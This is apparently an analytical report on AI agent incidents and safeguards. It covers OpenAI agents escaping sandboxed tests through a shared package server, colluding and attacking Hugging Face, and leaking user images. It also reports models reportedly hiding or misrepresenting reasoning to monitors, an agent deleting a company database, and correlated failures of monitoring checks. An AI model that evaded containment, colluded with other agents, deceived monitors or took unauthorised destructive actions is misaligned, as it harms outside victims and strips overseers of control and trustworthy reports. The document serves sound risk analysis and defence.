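The search also found harm to OpenAI's own users. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026), in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, report that agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI would not say when, or whether the images showed real people. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) explains that data could leak this way because agents in the research environment had sent training and testing material to outside services while using them. OpenAI had said in August that the Hugging Face incident did not affect customer data. That can still be true, since the leak was a separate matter, but a customer who read only that statement would have been falsely reassured.

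The cost of the search resulted from lost oversight. Nobody looked closely at the records when the agents produced them, so OpenAI had to work through months of them afterwards while the victims waited to hear. This is not cost escalation in the strict sense, because OpenAI decided to pay for the search and could stop.

The research delay may have cost OpenAI more than the search. OpenAI shut down the research model on 25 July and paused part of the training of the models it was preparing for release. The pause for one of these, Astra, lasted two weeks, according to the journalist Alex Heath, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi. At the end of August, OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

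## Whether the combined risk exceeds the sum, and whether it could be catastrophic

OpenAI held back its largest training run even though its agents had done fairly limited damage at Hugging Face. That much caution makes sense only if incidents of this size can be signs of far worse ones. One argument for this possibility is that loss of control, cost escalation, security vulnerabilities and dependency failures have common causes, so they occur together and do more harm than they would separately.

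### When two failures cost more than their sum

If the costs of two failures simply add up, the average loss is the same whether or not the failures tend to coincide. Suppose the ledger agent has a 1% chance each year of ruining the ledger, the backup has a 1% chance of being unusable, and either problem alone costs $10,000 to fix. The company then loses $200 a year on average. If the two problems tend to occur in the same year, the company has fewer years with losses, but the losses in those years are larger on average.

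The combined risk exceeds the sum of the separate risks if the two problems cost more than $20,000 when they occur together, as they would here. A company with a ruined ledger and no backup has to reconstruct its books, which might cost $1 million. If the problems are independent, both occur in one year out of 10,000, which raises the average loss to about $300. If a tenth of each problem's occurrences have a common cause, both occur in about one year out of 900, and the average loss is about $1,260.

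These numbers are invented, but the deletion at PocketOS followed the same pattern. The customers lost their Saturday because the deletion removed the ordinary backups as well as the data. The combined risk exceeds the sum mainly when one failure removes the protection against another.

### From small incidents to a catastrophe

The full argument has four premises:

1. The four risks share causes, because agents have broad access, pursue open-ended goals and act quickly.
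2. Safeguards therefore fail together.
3. The damage grows as agents become more capable and gain more access.
4. Safeguards are not improving as fast as agents.

The conclusion is that everyday incidents are evidence of catastrophic risk. Few people defend the whole argument in this form, but most of the public dispute is about its individual premises.

"Catastrophic" can describe harm to a single organization, such as a small company losing its only copy of its data. It is easy to show that an agent might cause that. The people most worried about AI usually use the word for harm to a whole society, up to human extinction, and showing that agents might cause harm on that scale takes much more argument.

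### Do the incident counts show common causes?

The real cases offer some evidence that the risks share causes. The agents at PocketOS, on DN42 and in the $50,000 ledger case all had more access than their tasks needed, and all acted faster than anyone responded. But an agent without access can't do any harm, so every incident will involve access. Showing that broad access causes several risks at once would require comparing agents that have it with agents that don't.

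Nobody has published that comparison, but two collections of incidents are close enough to be useful. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) studies complaints that users filed on GitHub about coding models and tools. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), produced for the security company Cyera, collects public reports of incidents.

| | Al Hasan and Biswas | Halamish and Tokarev |
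|---|---|---|
| Starting material | 16,586 issues from 13 public repositories | 7,246 records from incident databases, research, the press and forums |
| Method of sorting | Three language models voted, then people read the remaining 789 | Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the records, then people reviewed the results |
| Confirmed cases | 547 | 344, including 188 without an attacker |
| Access | 100 authorisation bypasses (18.3%) | 59 cases of weak access rules, bypassed guardrails or extra privileges |
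| Destruction | 134 destructive operations (24.5%) | 65 deletions |
| Money | 48 cases of financial loss (8.8%) | 19 cases of financial harm |
| Share involving several risks | Not reported | Not reported |

Al Hasan and Biswas sorted problems into 33 types and allowed an incident to have more than one. The labels add up to about 990, or 1.8 per incident, but this is weak evidence that the four risks occur together, because the 33 types are much narrower than the four risks. For example, an agent that falsely claims to have restored a file and then forges a log to support the claim gets two labels for one kind of trouble.

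The category counts in the Cyera collection add up to 218, but there are only 188 cases, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. If the extra 30 come from cases counted in more than one category, at most 16% of cases were counted that way, so overlap occurs but may be uncommon.

The GitHub study supports access as a common cause better than it supports speed or open-ended goals, which it did not measure. More than 65% of its incidents arose while agents were fixing bugs or setting up systems, jobs that require permission to change things. The two most common contributing factors were that agents failed to prioritize the user's instructions (44.6% of incidents) and treated sensitive files like any others (25.8%). These are mostly weaknesses of the model, so narrower access would limit the damage they cause but would not fix them.

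Both collections overstate some things. People complain more readily about deleted projects than about slightly worse code, so it isn't surprising that Al Hasan and Biswas rated nearly 60% of incidents high or critical. Neither collection counts successful runs, so neither can show how often agents fail. Cases in the Cyera collection rose sharply from December 2025, after only 27 between January and November, but the number of agents also rose.

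Collections also repeat errors from early reports. Halamish and Tokarev write that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, but Railway later restored it, apparently in full. They also list three separate incidents in which agents stuck in loops ran up a $47,000 bill, which could be a coincidence or could be one story retold with different details. Their cases of disrupted services include stalled robotaxis, which have little to do with tool-using agents.

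The incidents the collections miss may matter more. Halamish and Tokarev think access failures and leaks are heavily underreported, because companies can quietly revoke an excessive permission or replace a leaked password, and leaks often go unnoticed. Cyera sells data security and benefits if people believe this, but the reasoning is sound. Slow losses are also easy to miss. One developer in the GitHub study discovered after six months that an agent had set up an oversized database, which cost $2,400 for a system that should have cost about $30. Neither collection counts dependency failures as a category, because both classify incidents by what the agent did, not by what broke first.

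If the risks do share causes, a single precaution can also reduce several of them at once. A company does this when it takes away a password its agent doesn't need.

### How often two safeguards fail together

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that one can fail without causing harm. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI safety needs this approach because no single technique is dependable enough. But the approach works only if the safeguards fail at different times, and a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several of them, removes the protection.

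*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, describes how to include common causes in the calculation. Let *c* be the chance that a common cause defeats both safeguards when someone needs them. Let *a* and *b* be the chances that each fails for its own reasons when no common cause is present. The chance that both fail is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *a* × *b*

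Suppose each of two safeguards fails in 1% of uses. Without a common cause, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 of uses, or once in 10,000. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a common cause, that cause makes both fail in 0.1% of uses (*c*), and each fails separately in about 0.9% (*a* and *b*). Both then fail in about 0.00108 of uses, or once in 925. That is almost eleven times as often, and the common cause produces more than nine in ten of these double failures.

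| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards both fail | Three safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 10,000 | Once in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | Once in 5,050 | Once in 9,900 |
| 10% | Once in 925 | Once in 999 |
| 50% | Once in 199 | Once in 200 |

The right-hand column assumes that the common cause defeats all three safeguards. At a share of 10%, a third safeguard with the same weakness adds almost no protection, so the company would do better to find the weakness.

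The effect is larger when many agents try. If 1,200 agents, about the number on OpenAI's message board, each tested a pair of safeguards once, the chance that at least one got through would be 11% with independent safeguards and 73% with the 10% share. Agents that tell each other what they learn don't try at random, so the real chance could be higher.

Safeguards can fail together from a mundane common cause. Two monitoring programs may run on the same model and miss the same things. A spending limit and an activity log may both depend on the harness, so that neither covers a program the agent starts outside it. At OpenAI, some agents were supposed to have no contact with each other and no access to the internet, but they got around both restrictions through the same package server. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* therefore recommends overlapping, independent safeguards.

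Software engineers have known for decades that it is hard to make programs fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents, using 23 models, and also found substantial common failures. Using models from different firms reduces common failures, but not enough to make the failures independent. Models' errors seem to become more alike as the models improve.

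Nobody has measured the share for the safeguards on agents in everyday use. The nearest evidence is a laboratory study, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested checks that approve or block an agent's action before it happens. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. One check was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

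Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. In the formula, that is equivalent to a common cause for nearly half of each judge's misses. Only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of these judges, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. The share of misses with a common cause could therefore plausibly be anything from almost nothing to a half, depending on how different the two safeguards are. One tenth is a reasonable illustration, but not a figure to rely on in a safety calculation.

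Yang also found that improving one safeguard doesn't always improve the combination. Adding rules reduced the rule set's misses by about a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through. The study is limited because nobody was trying to beat the checks, and the rules missed more than half of a set of actions from an unfamiliar field. Yang also could not tell how much of the judges' agreement came from a shared weakness and how much from actions that were hard to recognise, though the result for a deployer is the same either way.

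The strongest reply to the claim that safeguards fail together is that a shared cause of risk doesn't necessarily disable the safeguards. Broad access let the agent at PocketOS delete data, but Railway's off-site backups survived because they didn't depend on anything the agent could reach. In several other cases, there was no second safeguard to fail. The DN42 operator had no working spending limit, and nobody was watching Anthropic's test runs. Anthropic listed several measures that could have prevented its incidents, including checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs live. Missing safeguards are a serious problem, but they are much easier to fix than safeguards that share a hidden weakness.

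### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

After studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a broader theory of how safeguards fail. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex, so parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one event follows another before people can step in. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) applies this to AI and argues that minor failures can combine into a catastrophe even if each component seems to work as intended. More safeguards may not help, because each one adds new interactions.

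Agents fit parts of this description well. A nine-second deletion is an example of very tight coupling, and nobody at OpenAI had foreseen that a package server would be used as a message board. Agents can also be coupled to each other. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that bad behaviour spreads faster among agents that are very similar and trust one another, even if they would not each have chosen it alone. One of OpenAI's agents paused because it thought an attack was wrong, then carried on when another agent told it to.

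Perrow's theory has had critics since the 1980s. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control pointed out that these systems are complex and tightly coupled but rarely have serious accidents, which they credited to training, spare capacity and a habit of reporting small errors. Critics also object that the theory is hard to test, since after any accident someone can describe the system as complex and tightly coupled. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts the theory as a starting point but says that applying it to a particular AI system requires an account of the interactions that matter in that system. Engineers in the tradition of Nancy Leveson agree that accidents can happen even when every part works, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), but they treat a hazard as something designers can remove or control once they have identified it.

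The sociologist Diane Vaughan's explanation of the 1986 Challenger disaster may fit OpenAI's case better. Vaughan argued that NASA gradually came to accept warning signs as normal because earlier flights had survived them, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies the idea to AI. OpenAI's staff noticed their agents' activity several times before the attack on Hugging Face and let the tests continue or resume. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, quotes an OpenAI employee who told Booth that related incidents had been happening internally for a while.

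Perrow's theory helps explain how the agents found a way out, and Vaughan's helps explain why they had two months to use it. How worried we should be depends partly on which theory is right. Perrow's implies that careful management can't prevent every accident, so the remedy is to slow the system down or give it up. If Vaughan is right, a more alert company could have stopped the agents in May, but this offers little reassurance because companies under heavy competitive pressure tend not to stay alert.

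### Does damage grow with capability and access?

The GitHub study offers direct evidence that an agent's access affects how severe its failures are. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 65.1% of the failures in bug fixing and 68.4% of those in system set-up as high or critical. They gave lower ratings to more than half of the failures in writing documentation or improving a program's performance. The study contains only failures that people reported, so the exact percentages mean little, but the direction is what one would expect, because an agent that can change more can break more.

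Capability is more complicated, because a more capable model can do more damage but may also make fewer mistakes. In a safety report quoted by thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unauthorised actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, though the rates were still low. OpenAI suspected that greater persistence was partly to blame. It also warns that agents can combine weaknesses that look minor when assessed separately.

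However, the newest of the three models in Anthropic's July disclosure was the only one that stopped by itself once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic warned against drawing strong conclusions from three isolated incidents. Its later experiments gave firmer evidence. In them, Mythos 5.1 was much less willing than Mythos 5 to take a severely harmful action. Some ordinary failures may also be becoming less common. In the GitHub study, the number of labels for agents that forgot earlier instructions or the state of a project fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026.

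Total harm depends on the number of agent runs, the share that cause an incident and the damage per incident. Downloads of MCP's developer kits grew almost eightfold in the year to November 2026. If the number of runs grew equally fast, the share causing an incident would have had to fall almost eightfold to keep the number of incidents steady, and total harm would still have risen if the average incident did more damage. Such an improvement is possible but can't be assumed.

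A coding agent with wider permissions might delete ten databases instead of one, but extending that trend doesn't lead to human extinction. The incidents more relevant to catastrophe are those in which agents got around restrictions, recruited others and continued despite recognising that they should stop, because a large loss of control would probably require the same behaviour. The one attack on Hugging Face is therefore better evidence about catastrophic risk than the several hundred failures in the GitHub study.

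### Whether safeguards are keeping pace

Much of the recent evidence that safeguards are falling behind comes from people inside the companies. Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees at both firms no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The story's more than two dozen sources described these models as difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and said the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. OpenAI had found little evidence in July that its agents tried to deceive human reviewers, so such deception would be an important change.

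Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. It also said that it might slow down or hold back, even at a cost, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to do more security work. Its point about internal models is a good one, because the models in its own incidents and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in internal tests. A ban on public release would not have prevented those incidents or the attack.

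The story is decent evidence of what many informed people believe. It is weaker evidence about the models, since Mills doesn't describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to judge them, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Still, unlike most of their critics, these employees have seen the models.

The best objection is that safeguards can improve very quickly once a company tries. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced alerts that reach staff within 30 minutes and automatically pause the work if nobody resolves the problem. It also ran its products' automatic reviewer on records of the attack and, according to its technical report, the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Together with the possible 100-fold drop in attacks under ChatGPT's ordinary set-up, this suggests that OpenAI's failure in July came more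 from unwillingness to use its safeguards than from a lack of them.

The employee whom thezvi quotes said that the company tries to patch each escape but cannot anticipate everything a creative AI might do. In the same post, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that sandboxes are notoriously insecure and that an environment connected to a package server was never properly sealed. They can both be right, because OpenAI could have built a much better sandbox and a more capable model might still have escaped from it.

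The claim that safeguards are falling behind models is a judgement, because there is no common unit for comparing their progress. It seems more likely to be true of the companies' unreleased models than of an accounting agent with a hard spending cap. A more capable model doesn't weaken the cap, provided the agent can't access whatever enforces it.

### What the incidents prove

OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world because capable agents can now get around technical controls, cooperate through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that nobody ordered. In July, Anthropic judged its own incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though by September it put more of the blame on the models. The companies were assessing different circumstances, since OpenAI's agents broke out, whereas Anthropic's already had internet access.

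Some security practitioners see familiar mistakes in both incidents. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, says that Anthropic's models exploited weak passwords and other common faults, and that the usual defences stop an AI just as they stop a person. He regards both incidents as failures of containment. His account fairly explains how the victims could have protected themselves, but not why a program asked to take a test attacked a stranger. McKerchar also says that alignment has become a practical concern for security teams, so his view is closer to that of people who are worried than his advice about passwords suggests.

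The economist Tyler Cowen was somewhat reassured that the first serious incident was mild. The blogger Scott Alexander replied, in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, that you don't judge a hurricane by the light rain at its edge. If a danger grows over time, its first example will be mild, so we can't tell from a mild first incident whether the danger is growing or just small. Alexander is right about that, but he also assumes that the danger is growing, which is the question in dispute.

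Much of the disagreement is about how surprising the attack was. As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI agents will eventually cause a catastrophe, and a 90% chance of seeing an attack like this first if they do. If they also think careless testing makes such an attack 60% likely even when no catastrophe is coming, the attack should raise their estimate of catastrophe from 10% to only about 14%. If they had thought the attack only 10% likely without a coming catastrophe, their estimate should rise to 50%. Reasonable people can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same attack, and those who expected it either way have little reason to change their minds.

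According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction above 10% within a decade but judged current models low-risk. These views are consistent if one expects models to become far more capable before anyone learns to align them reliably. The estimate is a personal judgment that nobody can check against past frequencies. It also rests mainly on expectations about future models, so a year without incidents would be only weak evidence against it.

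People who blame ordinary containment mistakes should worry more if agents escaped from a properly sealed environment with live monitoring and independent safeguards. They should also worry more if agents running under normal product safeguards harmed many organisations before anyone could stop them, or if outside reviewers confirmed that models deceive the people who monitor them.

Alarm would be less justified if stronger models, facing the same impossible tasks with the same reduced safeguards, attacked outsiders less often than their predecessors did. It would also be less justified if companies deliberately disabled one safeguard at a time and found that the rest still worked, or if the number of serious incidents per million runs fell and the companies published both the incidents and the runs. The staff who spoke to Mills say that some of the relevant tests have already taken place,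 so the companies could narrow the dispute considerably by showing outsiders the results.

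## Safeguards, what each one covers and where they conflict

A company with a ledger agent can protect itself without first determining how dangerous unreleased models are. It needs mostly ordinary engineering safeguards, such as spending caps, narrow permissions, backups and logs. Each safeguard reduces some of the four risks but does little about the others, and several interfere with one another.

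### Alerts and hard caps

An alert notifies someone that spending has passed a set figure, but the agent keeps spending until that person reads the message and acts on it. If the alert is sent on Friday night, the spending may continue all weekend. A hard cap ends the run without anyone having to step in. In guidance from July, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the agency behind Australia's official cyber security advice, lists alerts about unusual behaviour separately from mechanisms that interrupt or halt an agent.

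Large companies also discover AI overspending too late. Axios' *Databricks rolls out AI spend controls* reports that customers of the data company Databricks accidentally spent tens of millions of dollars on AI in a single month, and that traditional cloud cost tools often flag overspending only after it has happened. Databricks was launching a product to limit such spending, so it had a reason to mention the worst cases.

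Some controls that appear to cap spending don't stop it at the limit. AWS customers can have their account restricted automatically once it exceeds a budget, but this relies on delayed billing data. According to InfoQ, thieves with a stolen key could keep spending for hours before the restriction takes effect.

A cap holds only if software checks it before each paid call. Let *B* be the budget, *S* the amount already spent, *R* the money set aside for calls still running, and *m* the most that the next call could cost. The software should allow the call only if

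*S* + *R* + *m* ≤ *B*

The software can work out *m*, the most the next call can cost, in advance because it can count the tokens it is about to send and set a maximum for the reply. It is easy to forget *R*, the cost of calls that haven't finished. Calls in the $50,000 ledger case cost about $3.33 each. If a similar agent has a $500 cap and starts 200 calls at once when the recorded total is $499, the bill reaches about $1,165 if the software counts only finished calls.

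The cap also has to be outside the agent, because the model will usually, but not always, follow a limit written in its instructions. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's official guide, recommends limits enforced by software over limits written into a prompt, especially for riskier actions. A cap in the harness still doesn't cover any separate program that the agent starts, as happened in dev112's Codex session, so the company needs another cap on the key or the account. That cap may not hold either, since dev112's bill reached $812 despite a $600 limit. The company can check by putting a $5 limit on a test key and trying to spend $6.

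Rented servers need a different limit because they keep costing money after the calls stop. InfoQ suggests giving each agent its own cloud account and blocking expensive server types in that account. The DN42 agent's request for five large machines would then have failed immediately.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, limits what its payroll agent can do. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware outside the agent checks every action against the director's limits and blocks any that would exceed them. The cap alone wouldn't catch every error. With a $400,000 payroll and a 5% margin, the agent could overpay one person by $20,000 without exceeding the cap. Terminal 3 therefore also limits expense claims and which employee records the agent can use.

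### A cheap action can do a lot of damage

A spending cap limits what an agent can spend, but not how much damage it can do within that budget. If each step costs 3 cents, a budget of $1 pays for 33 steps. Deleting PocketOS's database took only one step, so a cap low enough to prevent it would also keep the agent from doing its work.

An agent can also do something permanent without a powerful credential. In August, ASD (2026) discussed an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not undo it. The harm was small, but no sensible budget would have prevented it.

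Companies can also cap the number of changes an agent makes, rather than the money it spends. If the ledger agent may edit at most 50 entries per run and misreads a rule, it ruins 50 entries overnight instead of four thousand. This works well for mistakes that build up one by one, but not when a single change can do the damage, such as deleting a database.

### Narrower access, and a person for the rest

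Least privilege limits what a single action can do, and a stolen credential is useful for less time if it expires quickly. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete. It also recommends checking permission at every request, since an attacker can exploit an approval granted at start-up and never reviewed.

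Credential expiry is a weak defence against fast damage, since a 15-minute credential lasts a hundred times as long as the PocketOS deletion took. It is better at limiting losses from theft. At the rate thieves spent Rod Danan's money, he would have lost about $5,000 instead of $10,138 if his key had expired after 15 minutes and they couldn't renew it.

Narrow access can save money too. The three-person agency that lost $14,000 had built a chatbot to run on Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, and expected a bill of under $100. But the agency's key worked for every model on the service, because in 2025 AWS had removed the setting for enabling models and left them all on by default. A key that worked only for Haiku would have been worth much less to the thieves, though they could still have used it.

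Isolation keeps an agent out of systems it doesn't need. By default, the drug company MSD lets agents built into other firms' software work only within that software. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, began by giving coding agents only to its own staff, for low-risk systems and without any MCP tools. Isolation doesn't limit token spending, because a sandboxed agent can still retry a failed step repeatedly.

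Approval is meant for the remaining actions that an agent needs to take and nobody can reverse, and the difficulty is choosing them. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, scored every type of request to its IT help desk by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check it. The agent now handles 60% of requests without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer signs off. It does not touch the remaining 10%, such as changes to security settings. If the ledger agent's 200 daily requests were split the same way, the accountant would review 60 of them in 15 minutes instead of 200 in 50 minutes, and do 20 by hand.

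Dayos's categories are sensible but not foolproof. It classifies access requests as fully reversible, and a reviewer looks at a sample every two weeks. If the agent wrongly gives someone access to a folder, the company can remove the access later, but it can't retrieve what that person copied in the meantime.

Backups are similarly limited, because they can restore a company's own records, such as a ledger, but cannot undo the leak of a customer list or an email that somebody has read. They must also be stored where the agent cannot access them and, as PocketOS's customers found, be quick to restore.

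Activity records help with all four risks, but only if somebody reads them in time to act. ASD recommends denying agents write access to their logs and requiring a person to review any request to delete a log before it goes ahead. With these safeguards, the records of the $78,000 Codex run would probably have survived, but the bill would have been the same.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it leaves alone | How it fails |
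|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap on money, calls or time | Cost escalation; loss of control that builds up over a long run | One harmful action; leaks | Counts too late, or misses programs outside the harness |
| Least privilege and short-lived credentials | Loss of control; security; cost, if it restricts what the agent can rent | Misuse of access the task needs; broken tools | Permissions grow over time, or a credential expires mid-task |
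| Approval for irreversible actions | Loss of control; some attacks | Costs made up of many small steps; wrong data the reviewer can't recognise | The reviewer is tired, uninformed or the wrong person |
| Isolation | Loss of control; security | Token bills; harm through tools the agent may use | A shared service or a wrong setting leads out |
| Backups and undo | Loss of control and dependency failures that delete or corrupt data | Leaks, emails, bills and most payments | The agent can delete the copy, or restoring it takes too long |
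| Activity records and monitoring | All four, if somebody can act in time | Anything faster than the response | Nobody looks, or the agent can alter the record |
| Pinned versions | Silent changes and compromised updates | Outages; wrong data; services that the supplier hosts | Known flaws stay unrepaired |
| Fallback suppliers | Outages | Wrong data; weaknesses that suppliers share | The substitute behaves differently, or nobody has tested it |

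No single safeguard covers everything, so companies have to combine them. Goel rates both human approval and sandboxing as high on security, but he rates approval as slow and low on autonomy, while sandboxing causes less delay and gets a medium rating on autonomy. These ratings are his judgement, not measurements, but they support using a sandbox wherever it is sufficient and saving human approval for actions the sandbox can't contain.

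### Where the safeguards conflict

Any cap low enough to be useful will sometimes stop a run that was going well. Smékal found that a typical run cost within a factor of 1.34 of the median. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a cap at 1.5 times the median cuts off about one ordinary run in 12. A cap at twice the median cuts off about one in 110, and a cap at three times the median cuts off fewer than one in 11,000. These figures are optimistic for work the agent may fail at, so a company should set its caps from its own records.

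A cap that stops the ledger agent halfway through a transfer leaves the books wrong, just as an outage would. The harness can avoid this by reserving part of the budget to finish or reverse the current change, then asking a person whether to continue. Short-lived credentials cause the same problem when they expire halfway through a long job.

A cap on attempts is easier to accept when a person can take over the failed tasks. Cyber Sierra, a compliance company in Singapore, has an agent that fills in security questionnaires. The software ends the run if the agent's output is not up to standard after three tries. The questionnaires used to take more than 100 hours of manual work and now take 15 minutes, so handing a few failures to a person adds little work compared with the time saved.

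Reviewing approval requests takes attention, and the usual remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. In CodeBuddy, the coding agent made by the Chinese technology company Tencent, permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. Each permanent approval reduces interruptions by letting the agent act later without anyone checking, although CodeBuddy asks again if a familiar command looks suspicious. GovTech instead let developers choose sandboxes in which the agent could run some commands without asking. That seems better, because a sandbox's limits still apply when the developer is tired.

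IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Rejection rates aren't very informative when bad requests are rare. Response times are more useful, because nobody can read a complicated database change in two seconds. A company could also include a few harmless test requests that a careful reviewer should refuse.

The cost of monitoring depends on its design. The ledger agent's 200-step run produces about 410,000 tokens of text, which the agent reads repeatedly at a cost equivalent to 4.55 million full-price tokens. A monitoring model at the same price adds about 9% to that reading cost if it reads each new piece once, by itself, and roughly doubles it if it re-reads the whole context at every step. Reading each piece by itself can miss the harm Goel warns about, in which individually safe steps form an unsafe sequence. A reasonable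 compromise is to read everything once and re-read the full context only before risky actions.

The records are also a risk because they may contain passwords and customer details. They can also show what individual employees do. Databricks' product monitors individual sessions, and a company might use the results to move inefficient users to a cheaper model or remove their access. Databricks says the monitoring needs relatively little data, but staff may still dislike being monitored.

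Databricks' product is a gateway, a program that passes requests to several AI providers and enforces spending limits on the way. This puts the cap in the right place, outside the agent and before the call, but it also adds another dependency between the agent and everything it uses. If two AI providers are each unavailable 1% of the time and their outages are unrelated, an agent that can switch between them has no model 0.01% of the time. Putting both behind a gateway that is down 0.1% of the time raises the total to about 0.11%. A company using the gateway is still much better off than with one provider, but it is without a model for about eleven times as long as if its agents contacted both providers directly.

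It also has to decide what happens when the gateway fails. If agents can then contact the providers directly, the spending limit no longer applies. If they can't, all of them stop. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when approval systems fail, and the same rule makes sense for spending.

If a gateway holds the keys to every provider's account, one break-in exposes them all. ASD warns that each component of an agent system widens the area open to attack. It is referring to tools, memory and data sources, but the warning also applies to safeguards, since they are components too. GovTech accepted this kind of tradeoff to make its MCP controls easier to use. Where available, a gateway run by the internet company Cloudflare replaced software on developers' own machines.

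A fallback supplier can keep the agent working if the main one fails, but any secret shared with both can leak from either. If each has an independent 1% chance of a leak in a given year, using both raises the chance of at least one leak from 1% to almost 2%. The company can limit this risk by keeping the second supplier's access switched off and sending it no data until it is needed, although the company will then have to test the switch-over with invented records. Staff can also be the fallback, but IMDA points out that they may forget how to do critical work by hand once agents take it over, so the company has to give them practice.

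Pinned versions conflict with security updates, but ASD asks for components to be up to date and for agents to use only approved versions that somebody regularly checks. Doing both requires testing updates promptly before approving them. A small company with no one to test updates may be safer with automatic updates for software from established suppliers and pinned versions for everything else.

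### What official guidance covers

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a document from several agencies, sorts the risks into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. It mostly treats these separately but concludes that they can interact unpredictably and are harder to contain in combination. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, agents keep handing unclear tasks to each other until the calls strain the system, and partial failures lead them to fabricate results that other agents accept as true. One agent then picks a malicious tool, which spreads false information and gains access to sensitive data. The document recommends analysing such chains with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from the engineering tradition of Nancy Leveson.

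In general, they advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the ledger agent and most of the deployments that have gone badly wrong. The advice is sound, but many companies have evidently chosen to use agents for risky or sensitive tasks anyway.

Spending gets little attention. The agencies discuss attacks that use up computing power, memory or calls, but mainly as a threat to the system's capacity, and they recommend rate limits without mentioning a spending cap. IMDA doesn't include cost in its five types of harm, which are erroneous, unauthorised and biased actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. It does recommend rate limits and alerts for repeated tool calls, and it warns that a mistake in one step can grow in later ones.

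OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a list of the top ten risks for AI agents in December 2025. Most entries concern security. One covers compromised tools and other suppliers' components, and OWASP (2025) also has separate entries for "cascading failures" and "rogue agents". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes cascading failures as errors in one agent that spread through connected workflows. The list therefore covers failures that combine, but none of its ten headings is about cost. OWASP's older list for language model applications has a cost entry, called "unbounded consumption".

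The US standards agency NIST is preparing sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents, framed around the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft open for comment until 18 December, classifies attacks on agents and ways to counter them, so it doesn't cover accidents that involve no attacker. NIST also has a series on how agents should prove who they are and what they may do, which includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury notes that such guidance isn't binding but often influences regulators and the terms on which organisations buy software.

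*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October by NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cyber security agency, CISA, is the US guidance that comes closest to addressing loss of control. Its ten voluntary practices range from preparation to public reporting. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them. One practice is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume, which might have helped OpenAI when it restarted its tests in July.

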